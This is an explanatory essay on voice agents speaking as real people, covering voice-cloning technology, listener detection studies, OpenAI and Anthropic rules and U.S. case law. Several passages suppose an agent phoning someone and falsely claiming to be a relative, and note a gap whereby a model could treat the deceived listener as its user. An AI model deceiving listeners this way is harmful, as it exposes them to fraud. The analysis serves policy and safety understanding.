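# When a voice agent should agree to speak as a specific real person

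## What it means for a voice agent to speak as a real person

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation in real time. Some voice agents talk only with the person who opened the app. Others place and answer phone calls, so they also talk with people who never chose to use one. Users ask voice agents to speak as real people in order to hear a comic impression, book a table in their own name, talk in their own voice after an illness, get a glowing job reference, or steal someone's savings. The companies that build the agents have to decide which requests to accept, and they often can't do so from the wording alone.

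Take the request "call Sam and be my brother". It may ask for any of three things:

- The brother's voice, meaning his pitch, timbre and accent. An agent gets these from a voice clone, a synthetic voice that imitates a particular real person.
- His manner and opinions: how he greets Sam, the jokes he makes, what he thinks of Sam's new job.
- An identity claim, which is a statement or implication to Sam that the speaker is the brother.

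Any one of these can occur without the others. When a user has the agent read a recipe in the brother's cloned voice, the words come from a cookbook and no one listening thinks he is there. *IMPersona* (2025) tested manner without voice by having 114 participants exchange text messages, in sessions of up to three minutes, with imitations of 12 real people whom they knew to varying degrees. The experimenters treated style and knowledge of the person's life as separate problems, since a model can get the person's jokes right and still invent a holiday they never took.

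A voice agent can claim to be a specific person without imitating their voice or manner. It can call Sam in its stock voice and say "hey, it's Ben", and if Sam hasn't heard from Ben in two years, he may believe it. Callers who pretend to be from a bank do much the same. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) prepared bank, tax, lottery and prize scam scripts, some with human speakers and some with stock commercial voices that copied nobody. Their listeners correctly sorted human from AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though the sample was very small, with only 22 people. A rule that forbids only voice clones would miss all of these calls, while a rule against "pretending to be a real person", read literally, would forbid a harmless impression at a birthday party.

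An identity claim becomes impersonation when it is false and the user means the listener to believe it. If the listener knows the agent is pretending, the same words are role-play. If the agent says that it is an AI calling for the user, it makes no identity claim and is instead combining disclosure with delegation (acting for a user with the user's authority).

Four parties have a stake in the call. The user gives the instructions, the named person is the one the agent would speak as, the listener hears the result, and the provider supplies the agent and sets its rules. The user and listener may be the same person, though they aren't in the call to Sam. When that request arrives, the provider has heard only from the user.

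What the agent should do then depends on who hears the voice, what the listener believes, who has consented, and what the call leads to. If the agent speaks only to the user, there may be nobody to deceive. Ben may have recorded a sample for exactly this prank, or he may know nothing about it, and usually the agent has only the user's word. The call could end in a laugh, or Sam could read out the code to the front door. These facts can vary independently. Ben's consent protects Ben, but it does little for Sam if Sam believes the claim and acts on it.

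### How voice agents produce speech

The oldest of the three main designs is a chain, or cascade. In the original ChatGPT Voice, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes it, one model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Each hand-off added delay and lost information such as tone. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed systems still use a cascade, typically with a separate component that detects when the user has stopped talking.

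In a cascade, a separate synthesis model produces the voice in the last step, so a developer can swap one synthetic voice for another, or for a clone, without changing the language model. This also splits the information needed to decide whether to refuse between the two models. The language model may write "happy birthday, I miss you" with nothing in its input to show that the line will be spoken in a dead relative's voice. The synthesis model has the voice but no information about why someone wants it.

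A second design takes in audio and produces audio within a single model. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked like this, though it still waited for a silence before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) writes down what such a model estimates:

P(Yₖ | Y₁:ₖ₋₁, X₁:ₖ, Xˢᵖᵏ)

Here Yₖ is the agent's speech in turn k. Its probability depends on the agent's speech in earlier turns, everything the user has said up to and including this turn, and a speaker input, Xˢᵖᵏ. Changing the speaker input can produce the same reply in a different voice. Because one network produces both the words and the sound, keeping the model to its assigned voice requires training and checks on its output; there is no separate voice module to lock. The user's own audio is also an input, so in principle the model has a sample to copy even if nobody uploaded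 one.

Full-duplex systems listen while they speak. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the standard ChatGPT voice in July 2026, decides many times per second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model, does something similar. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) explains that Moshi advances the user's audio, its own text and its own audio as three parallel streams on a shared clock.

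Full-duplex systems are built in quite different ways, however. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) counts more than a dozen new systems in the two years after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, and some of them only add a controller that stops the system from speaking when the user interrupts. *DuplexCascade* makes an ordinary cascade full-duplex by splitting long turns into very short ones. So "full-duplex" describes the timing of a conversation and doesn't by itself specify which part of the system produces the voice. In a full-duplex cascade, the synthesis step still produces it, while in Moshi the voice is part of the model's audio stream. GPT-Live offers nine predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person's. It also passes harder questions to a second model in the background, so the substance of an answer and the voice that delivers it can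 come from different models.

### Making a clone from a short sample

Cloning software has to separate how a person sounds from what that person happened to say in the sample. One common method uses a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from a single utterance. Training pushes recordings of one speaker close together and recordings of different speakers apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

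c = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of two recordings and a value near 1 means that the voices are very alike.

A text-to-speech model already trained on many speakers then takes the new text and the embedding and generates speech in that voice. Some newer systems work more like a language model for sound. They turn the sample into a sequence of audio tokens and continue the sequence with the new words in the same voice. Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning because neither method requires retraining on the target person.

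The samples can be very short. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) made each clone from one recording, and the recordings in their study averaged 11.6 seconds. Other researchers have used three or four minutes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report that a commercial instant-cloning service costs as little as $5 a month.

A clone made this way has none of the person's opinions or memories, so the agent still has to supply the words. The clone may not sound exactly like the person either. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* suggests that synthesis models tend to smooth out accents and speaking styles, which moves each voice slightly towards a norm.

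### Whether listeners can tell

A listener has to judge whether a voice belongs to the person it sounds like and whether it belongs to a person at all. Barrington and colleagues tested these judgments on separate groups, using 604 listeners and clones of 220 American speakers made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. In the identity test, 304 people heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking, without any mention of AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. The other 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

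In a larger and newer test, Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to its source only 59% of the time, but they matched two genuine recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. People sound different from one interview to the next, so a listener who notices that a clone sounds slightly off can attribute it to normal variation. Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through one web application, which probably explains why their real clips were so easy to match.

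*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that fifty listeners labelled 58% of voice clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a parallel test, listeners labelled only 41% of stock AI voices as human, compared with 81% of real ones. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have taken away some useful cues.

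The largest study of this kind suggests a different harm, that people are becoming more suspicious of real speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged genuine clips and fakes from 138 synthesis systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, although they caught only 61.3% of those from commercial services. But they accepted only 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7%. If that carries over to phone calls, the real Ben will have more trouble convincing Sam too.

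Practice makes people slightly better at detecting fake voices. Players in that game learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than fifteen. But in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their accuracy. The effect of age is less clear. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which older people did worse, while Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend. Their players skewed young, so the game is weak evidence about people in their eighties.

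Even professionals struggle to tell synthetic speech from real speech. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, whose job is to compare recordings for criminal cases. The pair detected 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from a 2022 open-source system but only 65% from ElevenLabs. In the Czech test, one examiner got every genuine sentence right but caught only 4 of 16 ElevenLabs sentences, while the other caught all 16 but called most of the genuine ones fake. One examiner then ran a casework-style comparison and failed to flag two of four ElevenLabs clones, whose same-speaker scores fell within the range of genuine recordings. The scoring software measures how well two voices match and doesn't test whether either is human.

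Sam knows Ben, while most of these listeners were judging strangers or public figures. It isn't obvious how much knowing the speaker helps. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve listening studies and found many accuracies between 60% and 80%, but the study that cloned a professor whom the listeners knew reported 37%. However, *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* found that people rated clones of a friend as less trustworthy than recordings, or about equally so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Those ratings measure impressions rather than detection, but they hint that friends notice something.

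Nearly all of these people knew that they were in a listening test. An earlier experiment gave no such warning, which makes it closer to Sam's situation. In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) had 31 people play a trivia game over WhatsApp voice messages and included one message in a synthetic copy of the narrator's voice. Nobody reacted. Afterwards, 42% remembered poorer sound quality, but only one person named a sign of a fake. Once the researchers revealed that one message was synthetic, 84% picked it out. Experts rated the copy only 3 out of 5, but it went unnoticed during the game because the players were concentrating on the trivia questions.

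Synthetic speech is harder to detect over a phone line, though the best evidence is old. Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, played 165 listeners real and synthetic speech, either clean or with the effects of a mobile call, a poor internet call or restaurant noise. Overall accuracy was 56%. Listeners mistook the two weaker systems for human about 20% of the time on clean audio and around 45% in restaurant noise, and the simulated mobile call had a similar effect. The strongest system passed as human as often as real speech did in every condition. *RVCBench* (2026) found that compression and narrowband phone transmission remove acoustic detail from current clones, which listeners may need to detect them. None of the newer listening tests above played its clips over a phone line, so their figures may well overstate how well people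 can detect today's clones on a call.

### What a live call changes

Someone who gets a strange text message can reread it and ask another relative before replying, but on a call the other party is waiting for an answer. Bhatti and colleagues argue that live interaction leaves less room for reflection, and they cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Distraction alone may not be the problem. When Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 listeners a simple memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders' voices, accuracy did not generally fall. But those listeners knew what to listen for and weren't being told that a relative was in trouble.

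A call also has nowhere to display a label like the "AI-generated" notice a chat window can show beside every message. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID, an inaudible watermark, to supported GPT-Live audio, and its public tool can detect OpenAI's provenance signals in supported audio files. That helps someone who has a recording and thinks to check it, but it doesn't help Sam during the call. Checking a watermark live is difficult partly because, according to *CallShield* (2026), leading audio watermarks need stretches of sound longer than a second and higher sampling rates than a low-bitrate call provides. The system the paper proposes can authenticate a caller live, but only between people who have exchanged secret keys beforehand. For everyone else, the agent itself has to make the disclosure aloud.

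Speech also can't be taken back, because the listener hears it as the model produces it, whereas a provider can scan a written reply and delete it before anyone reads it. OpenAI describes safeguards that steer GPT-Live to a safer response while it is talking or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. But if the agent has already said "Sam, it's Ben" when the conversation ends, Sam will think that Ben called and the line dropped.

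## What the providers' rules allow and forbid

AI companies write one set of rules for their customers and another for their models. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and those who break it can lose access. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. Both apply when a user asks a voice agent to phone Sam and speak as Ben, and one can allow the call while the other forbids it.

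### OpenAI's rules for customers

The privacy clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbids using anyone's likeness, including their voice, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A clause on deception forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

The privacy clause applies only when the named person hasn't consented and the use could confuse someone. Suppose a user plays a clone of Ben's voice at a birthday party without his consent and introduces it as a computer. Probably nobody in the room thinks Ben is speaking, so the clause permits it. It also permits a convincing clone if Ben has agreed. The word "could" makes the clause stricter than a ban on intentional deception, because a user can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. A good clone can easily confuse people by sound alone, so if the person hasn't consented,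 whether the clause permits it depends mostly on what the user tells the listener.

The deception clause has no exception for consent, and OpenAI doesn't define "impersonation". The broadest reading of the word would also cover the party clone. A narrower reading is more plausible, partly because the list follows a sentence about manipulating and deceiving people, and partly because the broad reading would make the consent condition in the privacy clause almost redundant. On the narrower reading, OpenAI forbids false identity claims that the user wants the listener to believe.

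The two clauses protect different people. If Ben consents to a prank, that satisfies the privacy clause, which protects Ben, but the deception clause still protects Sam, who hasn't consented to anything. If the agent says "hey, it's Ben" in a stock voice, the deception clause applies, but the privacy clause may not, because the agent uses Ben's name but not his voice or face.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, set stricter conditions for Prompt-to-Voice, a developer tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. A developer needs "express consent" and all necessary rights before reproducing any person's voice. The developer must also clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's indicators of AI origin in place, and hold its own users to the same rules. The terms have no exception for parody or for uses that would fool nobody. The usage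 policies seem to permit the party clone, but making it with Prompt-to-Voice would break the service terms.

Unlike cloning from a sample, generating a voice from a description can also imitate a real person by accident. A developer might ask for a slow, gravelly older man and get a voice very close to a well-known actor's. The terms forbid using the tool "to reproduce" a person's voice, which suggests that purpose matters, but they don't address accidental resemblance. OpenAI also excludes Prompt-to-Voice from its indemnity (its promise to cover certain legal claims against customers), so a developer can't rely on that promise if someone sues over a resemblance.

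The terms for the ordinary ChatGPT voice allow only non-commercial use and forbid distributing the output as a standalone recording. A user can ask for an impression but can't post the audio file. That restriction probably prevents some confusion, because people who hear a clip later don't hear the request that prompted it.

### From a label to a likely effect

OpenAI's 2023 policy required anyone simulating a real person to have either that person's consent or a clear "simulated" or "parody" label. A satirist could therefore build a labeled chatbot of a senator without asking the senator.

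That rule suited text chat better than phone calls, because an app could display "parody" on the user's screen and then call Sam, who would never see it. Under the current wording, a label helps only if it reaches the listener and clears up the confusion, and an obvious joke may need no label. The new test is harder to apply, because developers now have to predict what listeners will think instead of checking whether the label is there, as they could in 2023.

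The 2023 policy asked for consent or a label, but Prompt-to-Voice's terms require both consent and disclosure. Requiring both seems right for calls, where Ben's consent does little for Sam.

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024 and again in October 2025, when it adopted a single set for all its products. The latest revision, from November 2026, appears to have left the voice clause unchanged. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell model access, but none on likeness or impersonation. An older copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* on the software company Databricks' documentation site, from before OpenAI added law enforcement to its national security clause, has the same wording on voices as the current version.

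### Anthropic's rules for customers

Anthropic has no separate clause on voices, but its *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people in order to falsely attribute content to them, mislead audiences about its origin, or convince people that they are dealing with a human. It exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The ban depends on what the user is trying to do, rather than on whether the use could confuse anyone, which is the test in OpenAI's privacy clause. The difference is smaller in practice, because a user who relies on the parody exemption must have clearly disclosed the joke.

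An earlier version of Anthropic's policy barred misleading impersonation only when it was "without consent or legal right". A user with Ben's permission could have argued that fooling Sam was allowed. The current version drops those words and adds the line about passing as human, so the named person's consent no longer excuses deceiving the listener.

Anthropic also requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. On a phone call, that means saying it aloud at the start. Sam may not count as a user, since he only picked up the phone, but the ban on convincing people that they are dealing with a human protects him either way. An agent can meet the disclosure requirement by saying "I'm an AI assistant" without mentioning whom it is calling for, which is the fact Sam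 most needs to judge the call.

Both companies treat elections more strictly. Anthropic bars mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin, along with content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority. OpenAI forbids political campaigning itself. Its ban would therefore cover a candidate who phoned voters with a clone of their own voice, even with consent and full disclosure.

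More than one company's rules can apply to a single call. In a cascade, a developer might use Anthropic's Claude to write the words and another firm's synthesis model to speak them. Anthropic forbids using its products to circumvent other platforms' terms, so a developer who has Claude write lines for a voice clone that the other firm prohibits could be breaking both firms' rules.

| Rule | Must the named person consent? | Is parody allowed? | Must the agent disclose that it is AI? | Are some voices blocked? |
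|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Yes, if the use could confuse authenticity; consent doesn't excuse impersonation | No stated exception, but permitted if it neither confuses nor deceives | No general requirement | None by name |
| OpenAI, Prompt-to-Voice terms | Yes, expressly, with all necessary rights | No exception for unconsented voices | Yes | Any real person's voice without consent |
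| OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), preset-voice rule | Consent doesn't change the rule | Yes, in the preset voice | Outside this rule | Every voice except the selected preset |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Consent doesn't excuse misleading people | Yes, if clearly disclosed | Yes, for consumer-facing agents | None by name |

### Rules for the model

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The details here come from the October 27, 2025 edition, which OpenAI has updated twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), those updates were mostly about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, with some smaller edits. The notes mention no change on voices or impersonation.

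OpenAI can enforce a customer rule after the fact, by reviewing an account's activity and closing it, but the model has to decide during one conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with an answer. According to the Spec, OpenAI leaves some spam and scams to its usage policies and monitoring because the harm depends on how people later use the content.

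That argument works for a scam letter, which a user takes away and sends without the model seeing the consequences. It works less well for a calling agent, which is on the line during the deception and can hear Sam offering to read out the door code.

The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and the level determines who can change it:

- Nobody can override a root rule. The bans on facilitating illicit behaviour and on revealing private information are at this level.
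- Only OpenAI can change a system rule. The rule on preset voices is one of these.
- Developers can override developer-level defaults, such as the caution about giving medical or legal advice.
- Users and developers can override user-level defaults, but they have to do so explicitly. The default against gratuitous abuse is an example, and so is truthfulness.
- Context alone can override a guideline. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

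Under the preset-voice rule, a model that can generate speech should use only the preset voice that the user or developer selected. It may change its tone, pace and vocabulary as much as a human could with their own voice. So the agent can do an impression of Ben roughly as a friend would, with his catchphrases and his habit of trailing off, but it shouldn't reproduce Ben's voice. The boundary isn't exact, since a talented mimic can get very close. Because the rule is at system level, a user can't override it by consenting to a copy of their own voice. OpenAI would have to change the rule for that product.

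Truthfulness is a user-level default, so role-play is straightforward when the user is the only listener. Someone who says "pretend to be Ben" has explicitly asked for false statements and knows they are false. Sam hasn't asked for them and doesn't know they are false, and the chain of command has no level for someone who just answers the phone. A developer might even feed Sam's words to the model as user messages, since OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data. The model could then wrongly treat Sam, the person it is deceiving, as its user.

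Other rules give Sam some protection. The model should consider third parties when it interprets an instruction, and it should prefer actions that cause little disruption to non-users. The Spec also lists deception among the high-risk activities that an agent may not undertake unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorise it. A user can't authorise fraud by saying "tell him you're Ben", because an instruction that conflicts with a higher rule isn't applicable. A harmless prank is harder to judge, because it may break no law and the passage on high-risk activities doesn't settle it alone. The clearest prohibition is in the usage policies, which bind the customer.

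OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case, for a specified use and with safeguards. A bank that wanted to train staff with staged calls in its chief executive's voice might apply for one, although OpenAI's own example concerns national security.

A model might not do what the Spec describes. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and says its production models don't yet fully match it.

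### What to do when the facts are missing

The agent usually has only one sentence from the user and no way to check it, so it needs a default rule for what to refuse. Neither company explicitly states such a rule for impersonation, but their texts imply a fairly clear one.

Under the Spec, the model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and OpenAI counts unnecessary refusals as violations. In one of the Spec's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and declining is the wrong response. Refusing to do a comic impression for a single listener would be similarly unnecessary.

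The model also may not ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model would violate the rule by asking whether they plan to build it. By the same logic, the agent shouldn't respond to the request about Sam with "are you trying to trick him?" The question wouldn't help much anyway, because a fraudster would say no.

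However, the Spec encourages more caution in agents that act in the world. When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise harm that it can't reverse and agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. In the Spec's example of a business trip to London, before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. A phone call needs the same kind of agreement. The agent can ask "Shall I tell Sam I'm an AI calling for you?" without breaking the rule against probing motives, because the question is about how to do the job, and it brings out the missing fact.

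Together, these give a default that depends on who is listening. If only the user is listening, the agent should play the part in its own preset voice. If it is calling anyone else, it shouldn't claim to be the named person, and it should offer to make the call another way.

Consent matters less to this default than one might expect. Suppose the user adds that Ben is fine with it. This is a consent signal (evidence that the named person has agreed), but a weak one, because a liar could easily say the same. Even if Ben has agreed, that doesn't justify deceiving Sam, so the agent can decline to claim to be Ben without deciding whether to believe the user. Consent becomes decisive when someone wants to openly use the actual sound of a person's voice, and the provider then needs better proof than a bare statement.

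The default also shouldn't change when the user writes the script. The Spec lets a model translate or tidy up some content that it wouldn't produce from scratch, on the theory that the user already has it. But this exception applies only to information, not to actions. If a user types "Hi Sam, it's Ben, I've lost my keys", the agent still deceives Sam when it speaks those words to him.

### Substitutes

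A refusal harms an honest user much less when the agent can offer another way to get most of what they wanted. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer information on other options, such as appealing the insurer's decision or contacting a hospital's billing department. A bare "I can't help with that" counts as a violation, because wanting the claim paid is legitimate.

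A voice agent's simplest substitute for imitating a real person's voice is a generic voice. The agent can read Ben's birthday poem, or answer as it thinks Ben would, without sounding like him. This preserves most jokes and nearly all information, but it is a poor substitute for someone who has lost their own voice and wants to sound like themselves again.

Reported speech works well for messages, as when the agent tells Sam, "Ben asked me to say he'll be an hour late." The agent doesn't claim to be Ben, but it can still deceive Sam if Ben never said that, and Anthropic's ban covers false attribution. When the user isn't Ben and the agent can't tell where the message came from, it should name the person who gave it the message. If the user is Sam's sister, the agent can truthfully say, "Your sister asked me to pass this on from Ben," though this is clumsier.

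In a labelled sketch, the agent announces that it is an AI doing an impression and then does it. This suits comedy with an audience. A listener who joins halfway through misses the spoken label, so the agent may need to repeat it, or to stop the impression as soon as somebody seems to be taking it seriously.

For practical errands, the most useful alternative to impersonating the user is to call on their behalf, such as "I'm an AI assistant calling for Ana Ruiz, who'd like to move her appointment." The agent can do whatever Ana has authorised, and the listener knows who is asking and can decide how much to trust the arrangement. Some listeners will hang up on an AI, which is a real disadvantage for Ana, but it doesn't entitle her to have the agent pose as her.

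When the user has revealed an illicit purpose, offering a substitute for the refused help can do harm. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with a bomb but then gives the volume of a sphere of the same size. An agent makes the same mistake if it refuses to phone a grandmother as her grandson but then coaches the user to make the call himself. The agent can still explain that the plan is a crime, or talk about the money trouble behind it.

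### A flat ban or a test of deception

A provider could avoid most of this reasoning by banning real people's voices outright. A voice agent usually can't observe what the listener believes, and in a cascade the language model may not know which voice will speak its words. A provider can apply a flat rule without knowing either. Testers can check it by comparing the output with the assigned voice, and a user can't argue the model out of it by inventing a sympathetic story. OpenAI similarly defends explicit rules because they make behaviour more predictable when the model has little context.

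People may object to a synthetic copy of themselves or of a dead parent even when it fools no one. A ban also covers this objection, which a test of deception would miss. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* quotes Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., who answered the spread of such copies with "Please stop," though she wasn't complaining that viewers thought her father was alive.

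A ban on using real people's voices doesn't stop an agent from using a stock voice under a false name. It also blocks people who want to use their own voice and actors who have licensed theirs, and it would restrict commentary about the powerful. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI sees "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures in its video app Sora, provided that their estates agree.

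Judging requests by whether they deceive someone fits the harm to Sam much better, since it rules out the stock-voice call and allows the birthday party. But this test is harder to apply than a ban, because the agent has to guess what a stranger believes after hearing only one side of the story, and people planning to deceive have the most reason to lie to it.

The two approaches work best on different parts of the request. For the sound of a voice, a flat default makes sense in a general-purpose product, because most users can still have the manner and the jokes, and a provider can open a separate, verified route for people with consent. Identity claims have to be judged by whether they deceive, because the same words that the user takes as a joke could deceive Sam. OpenAI's rules already come close to this division, since the preset-voice rule governs the sound and the ban on impersonation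 governs the claim. But the preset-voice rule applies to the model, while the ban applies mainly to the customer. A calling agent that follows only the preset-voice rule could phone Sam in an approved voice and tell him that it is Ben.

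## Case: a comic impression of a public figure

A user alone at home asks a voice agent for ten minutes of live stand-up as the sitting governor of their state. The agent should do it in its own preset voice, using the governor's catchphrases, pet subjects and habit of answering questions other than the ones asked. The user is the only listener and knows that the governor isn't speaking. The governor hasn't consented, but people have long mocked politicians without permission, and requiring it would let politicians block any joke they disliked.

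### The governor's own voice

If the user asks for a clone of the governor's voice, the agent should decline the clone and still do the routine. OpenAI's preset-voice rule forbids the clone even when the joke would fool nobody. American law is less strict. The two best-known judgments on imitated voices concern advertising, and they distinguish voice from manner much as OpenAI does.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a Ford car commercial that imitated the singer Bette Midler. Ford's advertising agency had approached Midler's manager, who refused as soon as he learned the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her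 picture. A California statute on the use of a person's voice didn't help Midler, because the voice was Hedwig's, but the court still ruled for her. It held that advertisers commit a tort, a wrong that the victim can sue over, when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The judges added that they weren't ruling against every vocal imitation in advertising.

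Four years later, in *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld most of a $2.6 million award over a Doritos radio commercial. Waits publicly refuses to do commercials, so the advertising agency used Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of him. The defendants said they had copied only Waits's style, which the law leaves free for anyone to use. But the trial judge had already told the jury that it could find for Waits only if people who knew his voice would believe he was singing, and that merely reminding listeners of him wasn't enough.

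Neither judgment covers a comedy routine about a governor, who isn't a singer and isn't selling anything. Still, the instruction to the Waits jury is a good test of how closely an agent may imitate him in its preset voice. An impression can remind the user of the governor, but if people who know him would think he was speaking, the agent has copied his voice, whatever setting it used. The agent should be stricter when a car dealer asks it to praise this week's offers as the governor, because customers may think he endorsed them.

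OpenAI has faced a complaint like Midler's about one of its preset voices. In September 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her*, to record a voice for ChatGPT. She declined. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024 with a voice called Sky, Altman posted the word "her", and Johansson said that even her closest friends couldn't tell Sky's voice from hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice and said it was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson.

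The request and the refusal resemble the facts in Midler's case. But her claim depended on deliberate imitation, and an actress who uses her ordinary voice may not be imitating anyone. The dispute ended with Sky's withdrawal, without a court ruling. It shows a weakness in relying on preset voices, since a preset can sound like someone famous by accident. If a user then asks for that star's mannerisms, the agent may imitate the star much more closely than the provider intended.

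### A livestream audience

If the user streams the routine to several thousand people, the agent can still perform it without making the jokes kinder. But it should say aloud that this is a sketch, and repeat that for viewers who join late.

The U.S. Supreme Court protected a far crueller joke in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock Campari advertisement, labelled in small print as a parody, in which the minister Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed that award, holding that a public figure can't recover for distress caused by a caricature like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher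 knew was false or published with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

The Court also declined to make an exception for "outrageous" caricatures, because jurors would punish whatever offended their tastes or politics. A model that tried to decide whether a joke about the governor was too mean would have the same problem. It would do better to consider whether listeners would take the joke as fact.

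That question is harder to answer for audio than for a magazine page. *Hustler*'s readers saw Falwell's name and photograph above an absurd interview, while a clone would deliver the same lines in what seemed to be his own voice. Since listeners often mistake clones for real speech, an impression in a stock voice is much more likely to pass the *Hustler* test than a clone reading the same script.

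### A joke that could pass for news

The governor in the routine might promise to wrestle a bear for the education budget, or announce that he is suspending the fuel tax on Monday. When the user is alone, the agent can perform either line. On a livestream, the fuel tax line could mislead people even in a stock voice, because a viewer may think the agent is repeating real news. The agent should exaggerate the line until nobody could believe it, or step out of character and say it made up the announcement.

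The agent should refuse to give false information about when, where or how to vote, in any voice and however funny the rest of the routine is. Someone who believes it could miss their chance to vote, as could have happened with the 2024 robocall that imitated Joe Biden.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In September Newsom signed two laws against deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the same day.

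One of them, AB 2839, covered election-related audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block similar material.

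In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to. It penalised only fakes that hurt a candidate, and it applied even if no one had been fooled. He wrote that California could have relied on defamation law and fact-checking, or banned only narrower falsehoods, such as false statements about the time and place of voting. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's own lawyer wouldn't say whether it covered the Harris video.

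California had argued that the law didn't cover satire because satire doesn't pretend to be authentic. Mendez disagreed, since ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. *Hustler* was different because the Court started from a jury's finding that nobody could have believed the parody. Mendez protected parodies that some viewers had believed, so an American satirist may have a constitutional right to publish something that fools part of the audience.

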